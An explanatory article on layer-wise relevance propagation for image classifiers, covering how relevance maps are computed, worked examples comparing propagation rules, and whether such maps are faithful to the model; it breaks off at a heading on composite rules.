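# Layer-wise relevance propagation and how its explanations are checked against human visual judgement

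## What a relevance map is and what checking one involves

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual decisions of an image classifier, a program that labels photographs, for example as "tabby cat". LRP takes the score the classifier gave the label and divides it among the pixels. The result is a relevance map, an array the size of the image, with a positive number where a pixel counted towards the label and a negative number where it counted against. Displaying these numbers as colours turns the map into a heatmap. Researchers use heatmaps to find out what a classifier has learned to respond to, and they have commonly checked a heatmap by looking at whether its bright areas are where a person would expect them.

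A photograph of a cat on a road shows why that check is harder than it sounds. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and tried it on a ready-made neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For a rooster, the high scores fell on the comb and some of the feathers. For a tabby cat, they fell on the fur and also on the road surface under the cat, which resembles the fur in colour and texture.

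Perhaps the map is wrong, and LRP put relevance on the road although the road did not contribute to the label. Or perhaps the map is right, and the classifier did count the road as evidence of a cat. Bach and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation. They pointed out that the classifier processes the whole image and can use evidence away from the object, such as sky as a clue for an aeroplane. But for another cat photograph, run through a different kind of classifier, they described high scores on fur-like wood and plaster as "false responses", which could mean that either the classifier or the map was wrong. They report no experiment that would decide between the two explanations for either photograph.

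Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that it is hard to tell a model's errors from those of the method used to explain it. They added that people tend to favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely.

### From pixels to a logit

To a classifier, a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for this kind of network, has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 in all. A neural network turns this list into scores by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and puts the total through a simple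 function g:

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ,  xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the output of neuron i in the previous layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias of neuron j. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.1, and inputs 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the neuron outputs 0.3. If the second input rises to 1.2, the total is −0.1 and the neuron outputs zero.

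During training, a program runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the scores fit the labels. For the networks discussed here, the images usually come from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, so whatever the network has learned about cats is stored in them.

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to a patch of the cat's fur will therefore also respond to a patch of road that resembles it closely enough. Whether that response raises the score for "tabby cat" depends on the later layers, so nobody can tell by looking at the photograph.

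The final layer produces one number per category, called the logit, and the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. LRP normally explains the logit of one chosen category. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points out that an input that raises every category's logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. That input still gets credit in a map of a single logit. So if the road raised the logits of all furry animals equally, it could be highlighted in the map for "tabby cat" without having helped the network choose a tabby over a fox.

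### Attribution maps and the gradient

A relevance map is one kind of attribution map, which is any image-sized array of scores for how much each pixel counted towards a classifier's output, by whatever method someone made it. Many of these methods build on the gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is a slope: it gives the rate at which the logit changes when one nudges that pixel's value and leaves all the others alone. Multiplying the slope by the pixel's actual value gives a second quantity, gradient times input:

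gradient: ∂f/∂xᵢ  gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the logit and xᵢ is now the value of pixel i.

The gradient and gradient times input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Suppose someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add far more to the prediction if it went into the second investment. Gradient times input instead measures how much each investment contributes to the predicted $115,000, which is $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second.

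For an image, the second question is usually the interesting one. Bach and colleagues rejected the plain gradient as an explanation roughly because the slope at a given image has no direct relationship to the size of the score there. They wanted a decomposition, a set of pixel scores that add up, at least approximately, to the classifier's output.

Gradient times input comes closer to that. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as an approximation to how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation is exact for a linear model like the one for the investments, but it can be poor for a deep network, where the slope changes as the input moves towards zero. What a zero input represents also depends on how the images are encoded. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues rescaled the images so that white was −1 and black was 1, which makes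 zero a mid-grey. If white were stored as zero instead, gradient times input would give every white pixel a score of zero, however much the network depended on that part of the page being blank.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that a heatmap has meaning only relative to them. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Maps that disagree this much can't all be good guides to the same question about the model, so a user needs a way to find out which, if any, are.

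### Where LRP came from

A Berlin team led by Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University and Wojciech Samek of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) introduced LRP in 2015, according to *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a ten-year look back by BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute to which both belong. Samek recalls that the aim was to make a model's individual decisions transparent. BIFOLD calls LRP the first systematic approach to explaining the decisions of neural networks, which seems a little generous, since the 2015 paper discusses earlier work that drew maps from gradients. The newer part was the decomposition. LRP passes the score back from the output to the pixels, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer.

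Bach and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks and to bag-of-words classifiers, which were still competitive at the time. A bag-of-words classifier cuts the image into many small, overlapping regions and describes each by its colours and edges. It compares these descriptions with a fixed vocabulary of typical ones (the "visual words"), summarises how strongly each word is present, and computes a score from that summary. The cat with the fur-like wood and plaster came from a classifier of this type. For both types, they defined LRP by the constraints it must meet, without fixing an exact formula, so two people can apply LRP to the same photograph and get different maps.

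The method has since spread beyond photographs. Fraunhofer HHI's page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* lists extensions to clustering and to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. BIFOLD reports that people still use LRP worldwide and can apply it to large language models.

### Could a network take road for fur?

The classifier could plausibly have used the road. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, on an ordinary photograph of a cat, which it classified as "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. When they kept the cat's shape but replaced its surface with elephant skin, the network classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Since texture can outweigh shape in this way, a network might well treat a road that resembles fur as evidence of a cat.

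Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the images with mixed cues carried the false texture across the background as well as the object, which gave texture an unfair advantage. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy the network lost. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. Each piece was about 37 pixels wide, so the texture inside it survived, but for most images that was not enough for the network to classify them correctly. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

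Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, then argued that one cannot directly compare the accuracy lost to blurring and to shuffling, because the two do unequal amounts of damage. They used a separate set of handcrafted image features to estimate how much each manipulation reduced the differences between categories, and compared only manipulations with similar effects. They also replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion, because shuffling creates false edges between the pieces. In this comparison, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which again suggests reliance on texture. However, they found that blurring also weakened edges, and they limit their conclusion to the manipulations they used.

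I expect this dispute to continue for a while, but even a settled answer would not explain the cat, because these experiments measure tendencies over hundreds of images. A network could have counted this road as fur or ignored it, whether it depends mostly on shape or on texture.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They credit the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Their paper is about systems that process language, but the terms also apply to images. A relevance map is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people expect or find convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on.

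Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, apply the distinction to attribution maps and stress that the model itself may work in a way that people find implausible. A faithful map of such a model will look wrong. For the cat, the possibilities are these:

| | Map marks fur and road | Map marks fur only |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier used fur and road** | Faithful, but implausible | Plausible, but unfaithful |
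| **Classifier used fur only** | Neither | Both |

A person looking at the heatmap can see which column applies. The row is what the map was supposed to reveal.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

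Real cases rarely fit the table exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out. They suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. The cat's map, for example, could correctly mark the road as relevant but overstate how relevant it was.

To find out, one has to change the model or its input and observe the effect. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, does this with medical predictions: he hides some of a patient's test results, collects the explanation, then restores the results and records how the prediction changes. For the cat, one could replace the road with another surface and see how far the "tabby cat" logit falls. Choosing a replacement can be difficult. Bach and colleagues, who ran experiments of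 this kind on handwritten digits, warned that a grey box may hide a flower but will not hide a grey road. They also conceded that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap beyond "simple visual assessment".

The analyst usually starts by computing the map, passing the logit back through the network one layer at a time. Several propagation rules (formulas for dividing up a neuron's relevance) meet the constraints, so the analyst also has to choose which to use in each layer. The next step is to inspect the map by eye, which has revealed shortcuts such as a classifier's use of a copyright watermark to recognise horses. To measure agreement with people, the analyst can calculate how much of the map falls inside a region that they have marked. The analyst can then test the map against the model, for example by replacing the model's learned weights with random ones to see whether the map changes,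 or by removing the highest-ranked pixels to see whether the output drops. Finally, the analyst can give the maps to users and measure whether they predict or judge the classifier better with the maps than without.

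## Computing a relevance map, layer by layer

Computing a relevance map takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and store the output of every neuron, called its activation.
2. Choose the class to explain. Set the relevance of its output neuron to its logit, and the relevance of every other output neuron to zero.
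3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to activation times weight.
4. Add up what each neuron in the lower layer receives from all the neurons above it. The sum is its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next layer down, until the relevance reaches the pixels.
6. Add up the pixel scores and compare the total with the logit.

A colour image ends up with three scores per pixel, which Shrikumar and colleagues added together to get a single map.

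With xᵢ again standing for the output of neuron i, and zⱼ for neuron j's total before its ReLU (bias included), steps 3 and 4 are:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,  Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

Bach and colleagues call Rᵢ←ⱼ a message from neuron j to neuron i and offer this formula, which later papers call LRP-0, as a first possible choice. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to zⱼ gets a message with the opposite sign to Rⱼ. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero has zero relevance and sends nothing, so the division by zⱼ isn't a problem there. When zⱼ is small but not zero, the messages can be very large, and several of the other propagation rules exist partly to limit their size.

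Step 6 checks conservation, the requirement that relevance has the same total in every layer:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here f(x) is the explained logit, j and i run over two neighbouring layers, and p runs over the pixels.

### Why the logit and not the probability

Dividing a probability among the inputs can distort their credit, because probabilities saturate. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that adds two inputs and converts the total to a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that gives 0.5 for a total of zero and approaches 1 for large totals. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, so each gets 0.25. The first input's credit has halved, although its value and weight haven't changed.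 Its credit is 100 in both cases when measured on the total before the sigmoid. Shrikumar and colleagues made this point about their own method, DeepLIFT, but it applies equally to LRP.

Starting from one logit leaves the other classes out of the calculation. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) argues that this can assign relevance to the wrong regions. As a partial remedy, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest taking each neuron's weights into the final layer and subtracting their average across all classes from each one. The softmax probabilities do not change, and a neuron that raises every logit equally no longer gets any credit. To find out why a network chose "tabby cat" rather than "fox", one can explain the difference between the two logits by starting with the tabby logit on the tabby neuron and the negative of the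 fox logit on the fox neuron.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  f = 2h₁ + h₂

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the forward pass gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and f = 5. The output starts with a relevance of 5. Of its total, 2 · 1 = 2 came from h₁ and 1 · 3 = 3 came from h₂, so the hidden relevances are 2 and 3. Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance between the inputs:

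| Neuron | Total z | Relevance | Sent to x₁ | Sent to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 | (2/1) · 2 = 4 | (−1/1) · 2 = −2 |
| h₂ | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | (2/3) · 3 = 2 | (1/3) · 3 = 1 |
| **Sum** | | **5** | **6** | **−1** |

The input relevances are 6 and −1, which sum to the score of 5. An input's share can be larger than the whole score, as x₁'s is here, if negative shares offset the excess. The −1 for x₂ is the sum of −2 through h₁ and +1 through h₂. A heatmap would show only the sum, so a pixel that mattered a lot in two opposite ways can look unimportant.

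### Why LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient times input

Both hidden neurons are active at this input, so the network computes f = 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂ near it. The gradient is therefore 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Multiplying each component by its input gives 3 · 2 = 6 and −1 · 1 = −1, the same values as LRP-0.

In any bias-free ReLU network that uses LRP-0 in every layer, the relevance of neuron j is Rⱼ = xⱼgⱼ, where xⱼ is the neuron's activation and gⱼ is the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation. The proof works down the layers one at a time.

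At the output the claim holds, because the relevance is the logit itself and the slope of the logit with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for some layer, and take a neuron j in that layer. If j is active, the ReLU leaves its total unchanged, so xⱼ = zⱼ and the message to neuron i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

The total zⱼ has cancelled. If neuron j is inactive, it passes no relevance down, and a small change in xᵢ does not affect the logit through it. Adding up the messages gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, where the sum runs over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is the slope of the logit with respect to xᵢ, so the claim also holds for the layer below and, by repeating the argument, for the pixels.

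Using LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network is a longer way of computing gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues published a version of the proof in 2016. The result was a little awkward for how people had presented LRP. Bach and colleagues stressed that their method does not need derivatives, and *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) also distinguishes it from methods that use gradients. LRP is still not redundant, because other propagation rules give different maps.

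Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. They showed that LRP-0, with a tiny constant added to the denominator for stability, is always the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio g(z)/z replaces the slope of each activation function g. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is active and both 0 when it is not. For the sigmoid, g(0) is 0.5, so the ratio becomes very large as z approaches zero. In their experiments, the relevance then concentrated on a few pixels and the maps were not meaningful. They could compute the map with ordinary machine-learning software by overriding the gradient of the activation function, which took five lines of code.

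Gradients in ReLU networks can change abruptly, and LRP-0 also inherits this weakness. In the small network, if x₁ stays at 2 and x₂ rises from 1 toward 2, the output falls smoothly from 5 toward 4, and the relevances of x₁ and x₂ approach 6 and −2. When x₂ reaches 2, h₁ switches off and the relevances become 2 and 2. The output does not jump, but x₂ goes from counting against the score to supplying half of it.

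Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and measured the effect on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. The noise typically switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed the winning value in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The logit barely moved, but the LRP-0 map changed by a median of 1.5%. With three other propagation rules, the map changed by about 0.1% or less. A 1.5% change would be hard to see in a heatmap, but it is large for noise this faint.

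### What biases do to the total

Biases complicate step 6. A bias is part of the total zⱼ, so part of the relevance belongs to it, and no neuron in the layer below can receive that part. Bach and colleagues give the sum of the messages that do arrive:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

Suppose h₂ in the small network has a bias of 1, which raises its total to 4 and the output to 6. The output passes 4 units of relevance to h₂, which sends 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. The inputs again end up with 6 and −1, which sum to 5, one less than the logit. With a bias of −1, the output would be 4 and the inputs would still get 6 and −1, which sum to one more than the logit. So the same map can belong to logits of 4, 5 and 6.

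In a large network, the biases can absorb nearly all the relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri applied LRP-0 to VGG-16 on 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and found that the biases absorbed 92% of the logit on average. Individual pixel scores were large, but half of the relevance in the maps was negative, often alternating with positive from one pixel to the next, so most of it cancelled out. When they added the biases' relevance to the pixel scores, the total matched the logit to within about one part in a million.

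The analyst can therefore report the biases' share separately or, as Bach and colleagues allow, redistribute it to the inputs. With the bias of 1, an equal split would change the relevances to 6.5 and −0.5. This would restore the total of 6, but by crediting the inputs with a constant that neither of them supplied. Some versions of the rule leave the bias out of the denominator, which divides all of the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions and gives about 6.67 and −0.67.

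Whether the denominator includes the bias also explains an apparent disagreement about the equivalence with gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey limit the equivalence to networks without biases, while Ancona and colleagues do not. Sarpong and Commey leave the bias out of the denominator, so zⱼ does not cancel when a network has biases. LRP-0, as defined here, includes the bias, so zⱼ still cancels, and biases only stop the pixel relevances from adding up to the output.

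### Convolution, max-pooling and normalisation

The same formula works for a convolutional layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of a small patch of the layer below, so it divides its relevance within that patch. Since the patches overlap, a pixel usually receives relevance from several neurons. Neurons at different positions share the same weights but can have different relevance, so a neuron whose patch covers the road and one whose patch covers the cat's fur can pass down different amounts even if their activations are identical.

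Max-pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. Layer-wise relevance propagation usually assigns all of the window's relevance to the neuron that held the maximum. Bach and colleagues justify this as the limit of a softer rule, which divides relevance in proportion to each activation raised to a power p. For a window with activations 1 and 3, the larger one gets 75% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 2, and its share approaches 100% as p grows. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the same behaviour for ordinary gradients, which also pass only through the position of the maximum. The equivalence with gradient times input therefore still holds with max-pooling. Max-pooling can also make the map change abruptly, because when two activations in a window are almost equal,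 a slight change to the image can move all of the window's relevance from one to the other. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that this happens whichever propagation rule the other layers use.

Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's total using its mean m and standard deviation s over the training data, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. Once training is over, all four are fixed numbers, so the layer computes

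γ(z − m)/s + β

At test time, batch normalization turns its input x into γ(x − m)/s + β, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. An analyst can merge it into the preceding convolution by replacing each weight w with γw/s and the bias b with γ(b − m)/s + β, then apply the propagation rule to the merged layer. With LRP-0, merging does not change the pixel scores, because they equal gradient times input either way. With other rules it can change the scores, because merging can flip the sign of a weight and moves the normalization's shift into the bias.

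Some networks normalise with statistics computed from the image itself, so the normalisation layer is not a fixed weighted sum. For one early form, local renormalisation, Bach and colleagues propose replacing the layer with a linear approximation. For a more recent form, layer normalisation, Gibaru and Nyiri hold the standard deviation constant at its value for the given image. They did this for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network that also uses a smoother activation function than ReLU. The rank correlation between its LRP-0 map and gradient times input was only 0.12, so their equivalence does not hold for networks of this kind.

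### Many maps conserve relevance

LRP-0 is only one way to do step 3, because Bach and colleagues' definition of LRP doesn't specify a formula. The definition requires a neuron's relevance to equal both the sum of the messages it receives and the sum of the messages it sends. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a later review, likewise states that all the relevance a neuron receives flows out to the layer below.

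Some formulas that meet the constraints make little sense, as Bach and colleagues show. Their counterexample is a linear classifier, whose score is a sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, plus a bias. Suppose that one divides the score in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign:

Rᵢ = f(x) · |cᵢ| / Σₖ |cₖ|

The scores add up to exactly f(x). But if f(x) is positive, every input gets a positive score or zero, even the inputs that lowered f(x), so evidence against the class would appear on the map as evidence for it.

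The same trick works on the small network if every neuron divides its relevance by the sizes of the contributions. Then h₁, with contributions of 2 and −1, sends two thirds of its relevance to x₁ and one third to x₂. An even cruder rule would ignore the contributions altogether and have every neuron divide its relevance equally among its inputs. All three rules conserve relevance:

| Rule, applied at every neuron | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
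|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| In proportion to size, ignoring sign | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Equal split | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The equal split uses nothing the network has learned except the final score and the wiring. In a fully connected network, where every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, it would produce a flat grey heatmap for every photograph, and that heatmap would pass step 6 perfectly. Bach and colleagues do use an equal split for the last step in their bag-of-words classifiers. They divide each small region's relevance evenly among its pixels because they assume no further structure within the region.

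Bach and colleagues mention that one could add constraints. For example, where a neuron's total and relevance are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should receive at least as large a message as an input with a smaller one. This would exclude some odd rules, but neither of the two in the table. Equal messages satisfy the constraint, and the rule that ignores signs already sends larger messages to inputs with larger positive contributions.

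Conservation alone therefore cannot show that a map is good. A wrong total may mean that the code has a bug or that the biases absorbed the difference, but a correct total shows only that the arithmetic worked. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, acknowledge that a good decomposition has to meet other criteria, such as a suitable relation between a pixel's score and its effect on the output. In Gibaru and Nyiri's VGG-16 experiments, all six propagation rules conserved the logit almost perfectly, yet the proportion of negative relevance in the pixel maps ranged from none to half.

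Gibaru and Nyiri also tried to give the rules a firmer theoretical basis. They proved that once the proportions in which each neuron should divide its relevance are fixed, exactly one conserving flow matches them, and that LRP-0 and several other rules are special cases. The theorem does not determine which proportions are right, and they say that it does not guarantee a faithful map.

### What the numbers mean

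A relevance score is a share of the logit, in the same units. The 6 for x₁ means that LRP-0 allots 6 units to x₁ when it divides the score of 5. Samek and colleagues describe such a decomposition as explaining what made the function reach its value instead of zero. By contrast, the plain gradient for their photograph of a scooter was large on the empty street, because drawing motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score.

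Zero is a natural reference point for the classifiers that Bach and colleagues had in mind, where a positive score means the object is present and a negative score means it is absent. Zero is less meaningful for a network with 1,000 classes, because adding 10 to every logit adds 10 units to the score being distributed without changing any probability.

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 relevance equals gradient times input, so it can predict the effect of a small change to an input but not necessarily the effect of removing that input. Lowering x₁ by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, lowers the output by 0.6, which is 10% of x₁'s relevance of 6. This proportion holds exactly until x₁ reaches 1, where h₁ switches off. Setting x₁ to zero therefore lowers the output from 5 to 1, a fall of 4 instead of 6.

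Even the sign of a relevance score can mislead. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, h₁ is off, h₂ is 5, and the output is 5. LRP-0 gives x₁ a relevance of 2 and x₂ a relevance of 3, so x₂ appears to be the main evidence for the class. But setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 6, because the large x₂ had been keeping h₁ off. LRP-0 gives an inactive neuron no relevance, so the map does not show this suppression. Shrikumar and colleagues had this problem in mind when they argued that a ReLU neuron can carry information even when it does not fire.

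Ancona and colleagues warn more generally that scores from a backward pass are hard to relate to any particular change in the output. In the cat example, a positive relevance for the road means that LRP has traced part of the "tabby cat" logit back to those pixels. Replacing the road with grass could still lower the logit, raise it or leave it unchanged.

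## Choosing the propagation rules

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 only reproduces gradient times input, and in deep networks its maps are noisy. Analysts therefore use other propagation rules in most layers. Each of these rules addresses a weakness of LRP-0 but has its own drawback.

### The main rules

In the formulas below, zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to the total of neuron j. A raised plus sign keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, and a raised minus sign does the opposite.

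The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator, which keeps it away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) · Rⱼ

The sign in front of ε matches the sign of zⱼ. LRP-ε multiplies each LRP-0 message from neuron j by |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε). The neuron's inputs keep their relative shares, but a neuron with a small |zⱼ| passes on a much smaller part of its relevance than one with a large |zⱼ|. The rest is lost, which is why Bach and colleagues left ε out of their experiments on handwritten digits.

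On the ImageNet network they tried ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. The larger value gave coarser maps with less negative relevance. They suggest that a neuron's total input is often small because positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and that such neurons pass on much of the negative relevance. The epsilon rule suppresses relevance from exactly those neurons. They had checked this explanation on only a few images, but if it is right, raising ε alone can remove negative areas from a map. The effect of ε also depends on the layer, since 0.01 may be large in one layer and negligible in another.

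The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Lee and Millan Arias (2025) say in *Always Keep Your Promises* that the γ-rule is meant to remove noise from the map. It does this by shrinking the evidence against the class relative to the evidence for it. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) note in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the denominator can still come close to zero if γ is too small. The two papers define the rule differently. The formula above, which Binder and colleagues use, boosts positive contributions, while Lee and Millan Arias's formula boosts positive weights. The formulas agree after a ReLU, where no input is negative. When an input is negative, a positive weight makes a negative contribution, and Lee and Millan Arias's formula boosts that too.

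As γ grows without limit, the gamma rule turns into the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

The terms in the denominator don't cancel, so the messages stay small and the maps are smooth. But if the logit is positive, every pixel score is positive or zero, so the map cannot show evidence against the class. The map also barely changes when one explains a different class.

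The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1 and used α = 2 and β = −1 for their ImageNet maps. Many later papers put the minus sign in the formula and require α − β = 1, so they write the same rule as α = 2 and β = 1. Using those later values in the 2015 formula gives the negative contributions the wrong sign and distributes three times the relevance that came in. The 2015 paper also mentions α = β = ½ as an example. If a neuron has positive relevance, that setting assigns half of it, still positive, to the inputs that lowered the neuron's total.

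With α = 2 and β = −1, the positive messages from a neuron add up to twice its relevance and the negative ones to minus its relevance. This 2:1 ratio is the same whether the negative contributions nearly cancel the positive ones or hardly matter. These settings keep the map mostly positive while leaving some negative areas, but the size of those areas partly reflects the choice of β. The total absolute relevance can also triple at each layer.

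A bounded-input rule handles the pixels themselves. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. If pixel i can take values from lᵢ to hᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The numerator equals (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ⁻. A pixel with a positive weight receives relevance for being above its minimum, and one with a negative weight receives it for being below its maximum. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance for being black even if black is stored as zero, whereas LRP-0 would give it none. The drawback is again that a neuron with positive relevance sends no negative messages.

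### One network, seven maps

The two-input network from the previous section shows how much the rule matters. Its inputs are 2 and 1, its output is 5, and its hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ have relevances of 2 and 3. The table keeps those hidden relevances and changes only the rule that passes them down to the inputs:

| Rule in the lower layer | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
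| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 5.33 | −0.33 | 5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| z-plus | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Bounded input, range 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Most of the differences come from h₁, which receives contributions of 2 and −1. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts double, so the proportions are 4 to −1. h₁'s relevance of 2 therefore splits into 2.67 and −0.67. Both contributions to h₂ are positive, so the gamma rule leaves its messages at 2 and 1. The totals are 4.67 and 0.33.

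With ε = 1, the epsilon rule raises h₁'s denominator from 1 to 2 and h₂'s from 3 to 4. As a result, h₁ loses half of its relevance and h₂ loses a quarter, for a total loss of 1.75. h₁ loses the larger share because x₂ contributes negatively to it, as Bach and colleagues' explanation would predict. Once ε exceeds 3, the score of x₂ turns positive.

The alpha-beta result has the wrong total because h₂ has no negative contributions. The rule sends out twice h₂'s relevance as positive messages, and no input receives the negative part that should balance it. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the literature usually leaves this condition unstated. They repair the rule by using z-plus at neurons whose contributions are all positive. With this repair, the inputs here get 6 and −1, as with LRP-0.

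x₂ counts against the class under LRP-0 and for it under z-plus. Under the gamma rule, its relevance passes through zero at γ = 0.5. The network, input and class score are the same each time, and the arithmetic in the table is correct. The rules disagree because x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂, and each rule weights these opposite effects differently.

An intervention can help to choose between LRP-0 and z-plus. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 5 to 6, which fits the negative score from LRP-0 better than the positive one from z-plus. But LRP-0 is not always right. It gave x₂ the wrong sign in the earlier example with x₂ = 3, and none of the other rules in the table would correct this, because the inactive h₁ has no relevance to divide.

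### Composites

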